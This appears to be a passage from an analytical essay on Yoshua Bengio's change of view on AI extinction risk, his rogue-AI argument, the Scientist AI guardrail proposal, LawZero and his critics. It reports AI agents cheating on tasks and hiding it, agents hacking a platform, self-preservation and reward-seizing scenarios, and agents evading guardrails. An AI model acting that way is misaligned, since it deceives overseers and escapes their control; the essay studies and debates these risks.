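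The two accounts agree about the trigger, his grandchild, and the comfort he took in thinking the danger was remote. They differ on why he had been comfortable. In 2023 he presented his old reasons as mistakes that most of the field shared: human-level AI was far off, laboratory systems were incompetent, and nobody could design safeguards for unknown machines. He also mentioned psychology then, but in 2026 he put it first and treated the reasons as excuses. The letter also leaves out the weeks he spent looking for ChatGPT's failures and the long adjustment afterwards, which makes the change seem quicker than it was.

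Bengio had made the same admission in an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, where he said that, like many people, he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". David Krueger, who had seen signs in 2016 that Bengio's position was shifting, had worried about extinction as a master's student under his supervision, but Bengio said he "didn't really pay too much attention". Bengio thanked Krueger, among others, for help with the August 2023 post.

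Bengio's earlier worries about AI are one piece of evidence that his dismissal of extinction risk was motivated reasoning. He openly criticised some uses of AI. He campaigned against killer robots, and he told the podcaster Marina Mogilko, in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, that he stayed in academia when Hinton and LeCun went to industry partly because he disliked the idea of AI for personalised advertising. None of these positions required him to stop trying to build more capable AI. Extinction risk was the one worry that threatened his own research programme, and he left it to others.

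On the other hand, he had respectable reasons for his view in 2018. The systems in his laboratory lacked the common sense of a cat, as he told Takahashi, and many researchers agreed with him about the dates. The letter is also meant to persuade people at AI companies to leave their jobs, and a story about a decent scientist who fooled himself suits that purpose well. He may have made the story neater than what happened, even if he believes all of it.

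### Dates, arguments and feeling

Bengio summarized his reasoning for Obsolete. From Russell's book, he had started to see that making AI safe was harder than he had thought. Then he changed his estimate of when advanced AI might arrive. He described combining the two points as "one plus one equals two." Nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, he said, and it may arrive in five years.

The record supports this fairly well. In 2019 he thought people would probably solve misalignment "in the future", which is much less reassuring if they have five years than if they have a century. He could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions about what to do in 2019 and 2023 without changing his opinion of how hard the problem was. The April 2023 post, written before he had any need to explain his change of position, also gives acceleration as the reason.

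But shorter timelines can't fully explain the change. Before 2023 Bengio mostly refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, though in June 2019 he said it might be ten years away, well inside the range that later frightened him. He probably meant only that nobody knew, but someone who doesn't know whether a danger is ten years away or a hundred has reason to prepare for ten. And as Dafoe and Russell argued in 2016, even a distant catastrophe can deserve attention now. Bengio had already said that human-level AI might come early, but ChatGPT seems to have made him believe it.

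Bengio's alarm in 2023 must have depended heavily on having no solution in view, and not only on shorter timelines, because he later became more hopeful without expecting a long wait for human-level AI. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". In an interview with Mogilko recorded the same month and transcribed by The Singju Post, he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines". But he pointed out that the length of the software tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months, and thought this trend could mean human-level planning in about five years.

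New arguments contributed less to Bengio's reversal than the August explanation suggests. He had already granted the central one, about misaligned objectives, in 2019. The point about digital minds was also partly familiar, since the 2022 essay predicts that AI will surpass people because it has more memory and data. The arguments new to him in 2023 were about how easily people could turn a chatbot into a weapon or an agent, and these came from watching people do it. In the autumn interview he added another argument, that some people want to create AI that is independent of humanity, which could end badly even if nobody makes a mistake about objectives.

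The role of feeling in Bengio's change is the hardest part to measure. Having a grandchild can't have been enough to change his mind, because the child was 20 months old in August 2023 and so was born around December 2021, before Bengio wrote his calm essay about Nostradamus. More plausibly, thinking about the grandchild began to affect his view when his timeline shortened from a century to 10 or 20 years, because a catastrophe that had been abstract would now happen to someone he knew. He describes this worry in the Singju Post, recalling an anxious period when he kept thinking about what would happen to his children, until he found that working on the problem helped.

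Bengio's feelings help to explain why he took about four years to act on Russell's argument, but they don't bear much on whether he is right. If a wish to keep working made him dismiss the danger, fear for his family could make him exaggerate it, and he conceded in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting him.

Bengio's revised estimate of when human-level AI might arrive probably explains most of his change of position. His feelings seem to have determined how long he could ignore the other reasons for concern.

 

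Any such division rests partly on Bengio's memory, and he wrote even the earlier account nine months after ChatGPT appeared. His older statements don't always match his recollections. In August 2023 he wrote that it had "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge was dangerous or some code unfit to share. Yet in 2019 he had asked LeCun how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI. In 2018 he had told Ford that the fears were science fiction, which goes further than ignoring them. He seems to remember being less aware of the risks than he was in 2019 and, at least in the 2023 account, less dismissive of them than he was in 2018.

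## What does Bengio argue now, and who disagrees?

Since 2023 Bengio has made roughly the same argument, that companies are racing to build machines that could outdo people and pursue goals of their own, and that nobody knows how to make such machines safe. He has since proposed a remedy, an AI system with no goals, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit called LawZero to build it. Some critics think the danger is far-fetched, while others think it is real but doubt that the remedy will work.

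### The argument of 2023

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio set out his reasoning almost like a proof:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could pool knowledge with its copies and read far more than anyone can.
3. Developers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals, at some level of performance. Once they know how to build superintelligence, they could therefore build a superintelligent agent.
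4. If that agent's goals did not guarantee the well-being of humanity, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio calls such a system "potentially rogue".

Someone who rejects the first step would have to believe that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or can't be reduced to computation. The second step is less secure. Bengio noted that brains had evolved ways of learning that AI systems still lacked. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a large cluster of chips for training language models drew about a million watts.

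All four steps are about what people could build, as Bengio acknowledged. He then described how it might happen. In the simplest case, someone who wants to kill a great many people tells a superintelligent agent to do it. This scenario doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or a badly written objective, so most objections to the 2016 case for extinction risk don't apply to it. Bengio's 2016 distinction between misuse and a takeover by computers also breaks down here, because the misuse causes the takeover.

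Other routes require no ill will. Armies and companies may give their systems more autonomy because doing so helps them beat their rivals. An AI might also learn to seize control of whatever delivers its rewards, and would then have reason to stop people from taking that control back. Bengio compared this with a corporation. Society wants companies to produce useful goods but tells them to maximise profit within the law, so they find loopholes or lobby to change the law. The comparison shows how a crude objective goes wrong, but it is less useful for judging how far things can go, since a corporation consists of people who can refuse, leak or resign. Bengio asked readers to imagine a corporation that could run without people.

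One objection to this argument is that people facing a rogue AI would presumably have powerful AI systems of their own, and the well-behaved systems might outnumber the rogue. Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024) that the attacker chooses the weapon and could prepare a pathogen in silence while the defenders had no idea that they needed a cure. Human attackers mostly avoid such weapons because the disease might kill them too, but an AI would not face that risk. This is a serious answer for biological weapons, but it doesn't show that attack beats defence in general. Bengio said only that the outcome depends on the balance between them.

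### Answers to his own objections

In his July 2024 essay, Bengio answers about a dozen objections. He had made several of them himself in his 2016 interview, which the essay doesn't mention.

In 2016 Bengio said that people overestimated progress and underestimated how much science remained to be done. In 2024 he still thought that human-level AI might need new breakthroughs, but he said nobody could rule out that "some trick on top of current methods" would be enough. He suggested that the breakthrough would have to combine GPT-4's knowledge and language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Developers have since done something similar. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he describes how models now learn by trial and error to reason privately before they answer.

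He also applied his earlier argument for prompt regulation to the risk of extinction. Laws and treaties take years or decades, he argued, so a government that waits until human-level AI is clearly close will probably be too late.

In 2016, Bengio answered the self-improvement argument by saying that machines learn slowly and in specialised ways. In his 2024 essay, he takes up I. J. Good's version of the argument, which he had not addressed in that answer. He argues that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working without rest, and might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months. But he may understate the difficulty. The copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and a laboratory with a hundred times the staff but the same equipment does not make discoveries a hundred times faster.

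Bengio now thought it possible that researchers had already discovered most of the scientific principles needed for the "magical recipe" that nobody had found in 2016.

In a new objection, some critics compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however tiny. Bengio replied that the typical AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance, which is not tiny. He is right, but the figure is an average of hunches, and he conceded that such numbers could not settle policy alone. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million has no strong reason to adopt the researchers' estimate instead.

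The probability of extinction matters because caution would also delay AI's benefits. Bengio accepted that slowing down might mean that people "find the cure for cancer a bit later", which is a lot to ask of someone with cancer. The delay is clearly worth accepting if the risk of extinction is 5% and slowing down would remove much of it, but much less clearly so if the risk is one in a million.

### An AI without goals

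In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI can end up with the wrong goal. Developers may specify the goal badly, as with the coffee robot, and better instructions help with that. But even if they specify it perfectly, the system may learn a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training, which better instructions would not prevent.

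The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including flattery and lies, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to explain why people wrote it. Given a thousand advertisements for a miracle diet, an ordinary model gets better at writing advertisements, while a Scientist AI should explain them as attempts to sell something.

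Bengio hopes that such a system would have no motive to deceive anyone or to survive. Unlike the coffee robot, a system whose training rewards only accurate probabilities gains nothing from staying on or from the effects of its answers on the world. Predictions can still affect events, as when a forecast changes an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make a prediction come true by announcing it.

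They also claim that more computing power would make the system safer. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and a bigger machine should get closer to it. This is attractive because they think agents become more dangerous as they grow. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of full optimisation, which could take enormous computing resources, so it may not apply to systems built in practice.

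The obvious commercial objection to Scientist AI is that customers want agents that can book flights and fix software, and a system that only answers questions can't do either. The paper suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail for these agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the probability is above a limit that people have set.

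Small risks can still add up under a limit that applies to each action. Suppose the guardrail allows actions with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each just pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. So people would have to judge whole plans as well as single steps, or set the limit extremely low. A clever agent with a bad goal would also have reason to look for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly allows.

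Bengio doesn't expect people to do without agents forever. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented AI without agency as a first step towards safe agents. According to the Scientist AI paper, someone could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. Its lack of goals therefore protects against accidents more than against deliberate misuse by its owners.

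### Alarm and confidence

LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Fortune (2025). Since then Bengio has sometimes sounded close to despair and sometimes cheerful.

In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio saw a danger of extinction within ten years from machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In January 2026, he told Fortune that his research had made him much more optimistic. The warning returned to the news in May. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* presents it as renewed, though it also explains that the warning came from the October interview. Readers who saw only the headlines could have wrongly concluded that Bengio had lost his optimism since January.

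In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. Two months later RTL Today published *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), his starkest headline so far. The interview is a little milder than the headline. In the fullest quotation, Bengio says that the phrase comes from the companies and that they have a reason for using it, and he calls the destruction of humanity "one extreme" among the possible outcomes.

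His remarks at a United Nations meeting that month help explain how he can be both alarmed and confident. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he names three conditions for serious risk: a system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it act. If capabilities keep growing "and we don't solve alignment", he said, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will get through people's defences. He is pessimistic about cybersecurity and monitoring as a last line of defence, but optimistic about removing the misaligned goal.

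He thinks it can be removed because he attributes it to how models are trained. Bengio explained earlier in September that models first learn to imitate people, who have goals and want to survive, and that developers then reward them for results and approval. Flattery and cheating can earn rewards, and self-preservation is useful for most goals (instrumental convergence). He offered these as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour will get worse as models improve under the current training method, but a different method could avoid it.

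In his October 2026 letter, Bengio says that he has "never been more confident" about the path to controllable AI, but also that companies may be pushing humanity towards the brink. These claims are consistent because he is confident that a solution exists but doubts that the companies will wait for it. He also has practical reasons to make both claims, since alarm makes governments listen and confidence gives people a reason to fund LawZero.

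Canada and Germany have decided to fund LawZero. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, and in September the two governments announced the money. LawZero (2026) put the amount at "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars), though retellings tend to omit "up to". Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

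### LeCun, Mitchell and the Munk Debate

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because they had moved more votes, but a three-point shift in one audience is weak evidence of which side was right.

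Mitchell's best argument is about examples like one in Bengio's post of the previous month, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to kill them because the instructions were not clear enough about harm. Mitchell thinks it makes no sense to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but does not understand why they want the climate fixed.

That is a good objection to the example, since even today's chatbots understand that nobody wants the virus. But Bengio has a version of the worry that doesn't rely on misunderstanding. Corporate lawyers understand the spirit of a tax law and use that understanding to get around it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents in the incidents of 2026 cheated on tasks and altered their answers to hide it. A system that hides its cheating has presumably learned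 something about what its developers want. A superintelligence would know what people meant, as Mitchell's argument shows, but it would still need a reason to care.

LeCun argues that a machine has no urge to dominate unless somebody builds one in, and that engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, and favours machines that plan towards objectives with built-in safeguards.

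Bengio, who describes LeCun as a friend, replied to this kind of argument in the 2024 essay. He considered an AI that is given a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach under every reading of the rules, no problem arises. Otherwise, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it tends to find readings that follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. Societies patch their laws each time a company finds a loophole, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence. He added that engineers design how a deep learning system learns rather than designing its behaviour directly, and find out afterwards what it has learned.

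The last point, though strong against today's models, is weaker against LeCun, who wants to replace them. When a language model breaks its instructions, he can say that he never trusted that design. He and Bengio agree more than their public quarrel suggests, since both consider the industry's main method unsafe or inadequate and want safety built into the design. LeCun would build an agent with the right objectives, while Bengio would first build a system with no objectives. Bengio's plan seems more cautious because it doesn't require anyone to write down the right objectives before the machine is powerful, but LeCun's would give people the agents they want to buy.

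### The harms already here

Other critics object to discussing extinction at all. According to Lovely, the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, they think such talk exaggerates what AI systems can do and distracts from the harm these systems already cause. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some people have directly asked Bengio to stop talking about extinction.

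The critics' best point is that attention is limited. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition or on software that discriminates against job applicants. Companies may also welcome the claim that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

Bengio replied that nobody asks campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for the sake of child labour. Both groups want governments to regulate AI, and he thinks their quarrel mostly helps industry lobbyists who don't want regulation. He would see the case for silence if someone could show that catastrophe was impossible. That is a lot to ask of his opponents, and their argument about attention doesn't require it, because a possible risk can still get too much attention. Still, he has a decent record on the nearer harms, which he was warning about years before he took up extinction.

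The charge of exaggeration has become harder to sustain. Before the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In his Security Council speech, he acknowledged the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

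### Doubts about the remedy

The critics closest to Bengio accept the danger but doubt that LawZero can do much about it. They question whether Scientist AI would work as well in practice as in theory. They also point out that it may arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The funding gap supports their concern about cost. The Canadian and German money, even if all of it arrives, is about a thousandth of what Amazon alone plans to invest this year, though Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. A guardrail might not need to match every skill of the agent it monitors, which would make it cheaper, but it would have to model the agent's plans well enough to predict the harm they could cause.

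A working Scientist AI would also leave a problem that Bengio identified in 2023, which is that somebody could still build unsafe superintelligence even if people knew how to build a safe version. In his 2025 paper, he hopes that countries will find it easier to agree on limits once they can get most of the benefits safely. That seems plausible for medicine but much less so for weapons, where part of an agent's appeal is that it will act.

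For this reason he also wants rules. In 2023 he thought a ban on autonomy for systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be "a good start", but companies now sell such systems to the public. In 2024 he discussed advanced chips that would run only approved code. This safeguard could fail if training became drastically cheaper or if someone stole a finished model. At the Security Council, he asked for licences, mandatory incident reporting and compulsory liability insurance, and said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. Insurance would give companies a reason to prevent expensive accidents, but it would do less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

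By October Bengio doubted that enough regulation would come in time, and he appealed to the companies' employees. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had given speeches at the Security Council "very similar to mine" but had not acted as if they believed what they said. He rejected the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use such a system morally. He wrote that none of the companies is ready to build one safely, so people who put safety first should leave.

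The best reason to stay is one Bengio grants in the letter, that employees have far more information and resources for doing good than outsiders have. If they all left, the companies would presumably replace them with people who worry less. Bengio answers that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that companies sometimes put the next release ahead of safety work. Whether leaving would help depends on questions he doesn't settle, such as how hard these employees are to replace and how often they have stopped something dangerous. One resignation may change very little, but a few hundred at once could delay a model, and if those researchers joined LawZero they would also ease the staff shortage Bengio describes.
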